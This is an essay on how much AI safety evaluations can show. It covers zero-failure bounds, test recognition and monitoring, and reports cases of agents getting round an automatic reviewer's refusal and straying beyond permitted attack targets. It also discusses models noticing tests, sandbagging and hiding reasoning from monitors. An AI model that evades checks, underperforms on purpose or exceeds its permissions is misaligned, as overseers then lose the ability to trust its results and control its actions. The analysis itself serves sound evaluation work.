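We learn more about a model's capability from a success on a test than from a failure. While working on recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two that nobody had known about. That is enough to show that it can do so with those tools and that budget, and would be enough even if it had failed every other item. Showing that a model can't do something would require ruling out every possible combination of prompt, tools and budget, and each failed attempt rules out only one.

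Failures have often disappeared when someone changed the set-up, as happened with Astra on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 completed four Remote Labor Index projects through a command line and only two when it had to operate a desktop, though a difference of two projects could be chance. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. A low score can be due to poor elicitation as easily as to a weak model.

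Success is also limited evidence, because it shows what the model can do in that setting but not how often it will do it elsewhere. The success also has to be genuine, and GPT-5.5's attractive picture would have been false.

This asymmetry matters little to most buyers, who can buy another model if one fails with the tools they have. It matters much more when a developer uses a test to conclude that a model is too weak to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because careless testing makes that conclusion easier to reach. A persistent attacker may also have more time, more attempts and better tools than the testers had. A low score is therefore informative only if the testers try as hard as the attacker would. OpenAI, for instance, ran its cybersecurity tests on Astra without the safeguards that normally block such requests, brought in outside experts, and concluded that the model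 had reached the highest risk level in its safety policy.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

A developer may also want to show that a model very rarely does something harmful, such as deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose the chance of this is p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

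(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.3%. If people then use the model a million times in similar situations, up to about 3,000 failures are compatible with the perfect test result. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and it would fail about 100 times in the million uses. To push the bound down to one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

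The trials also have to be independent. A developer who runs 20 scenarios 50 times each has 1,000 trials, but if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, only 20 of the results are independent, and the bound is about 14%.

Some of OpenAI's results for Astra are of this kind. One internal test measures how often the agent tries to get round a refusal when Codex's automatic reviewer won't let it take an action. Sol did so in 0.29% of cases and Astra in 0.00%. If these are simple shares of trials, Sol must have had at least 339 trials, the smallest number that can give a share that rounds to 0.29%. With 339 trials each, Sol would have failed once and Astra never, a difference that could easily be luck. The upper bound for Astra would then be about 0.9%, three times Sol's measured rate. With many thousands of trials, the same percentages would be much stronger evidence.

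On another test, the rate at which a model strayed beyond the target it had permission to attack fell from 48.2% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra. A drop that large is a real improvement with almost any number of trials, but if there were few trials, Astra's true rate could still be a few per cent.

Testers can learn more from a limited number of trials by choosing situations in which the model is more likely to misbehave. OpenAI did this for computer use, and Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of the cases, compared with 22.0% for Sol. Such a test is good for comparing models, and it reveals kinds of failure that would take a very long time to appear in ordinary use. Its results do not estimate how often users will see a failure, because the tasks are deliberately not a random sample of what users ask. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, unless users run into situations that the testers did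 not think of.

Incidents can change an assessment more than further tests that find no problems. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Models that recognise a test

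All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but a model that can tell the two apart might not. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had models sort records of conversations and agent runs into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. That model is now old, and its successors are likely to be better at this. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model notices one unprompted, or that it acts differently when it does, but either would be enough to cast doubt on a test that found no problems.

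Test recognition can greatly raise the rare-failure bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 1,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 100 tests then provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. The developer doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, so it can't correct for this. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps if the model recognises nearly all of them.

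A model's ability to tell that it is being tested is mainly a problem for tests of what it *will* do. Knowing that a problem comes from a benchmark doesn't help a model prove a theorem unless it also remembers the answer. But a model could deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This possibility gives a low score another explanation besides weakness and poor elicitation, but it doesn't make a high score less convincing.

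Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using realistic files, tools and requests, ideally from records of actual use. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified the task as a possible test, though this works only while the reasoning is informative. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were explicitly asked to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. On complex tasks, Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed.

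The remaining option is to monitor the model in use. OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions in its products, and the classifiers stop activity that looks unauthorised. This avoids the sampling problem because the cases are real, and there is no test for the model to recognise. However, the classifiers can count only the failures they detect, and by then customers are already using the model.
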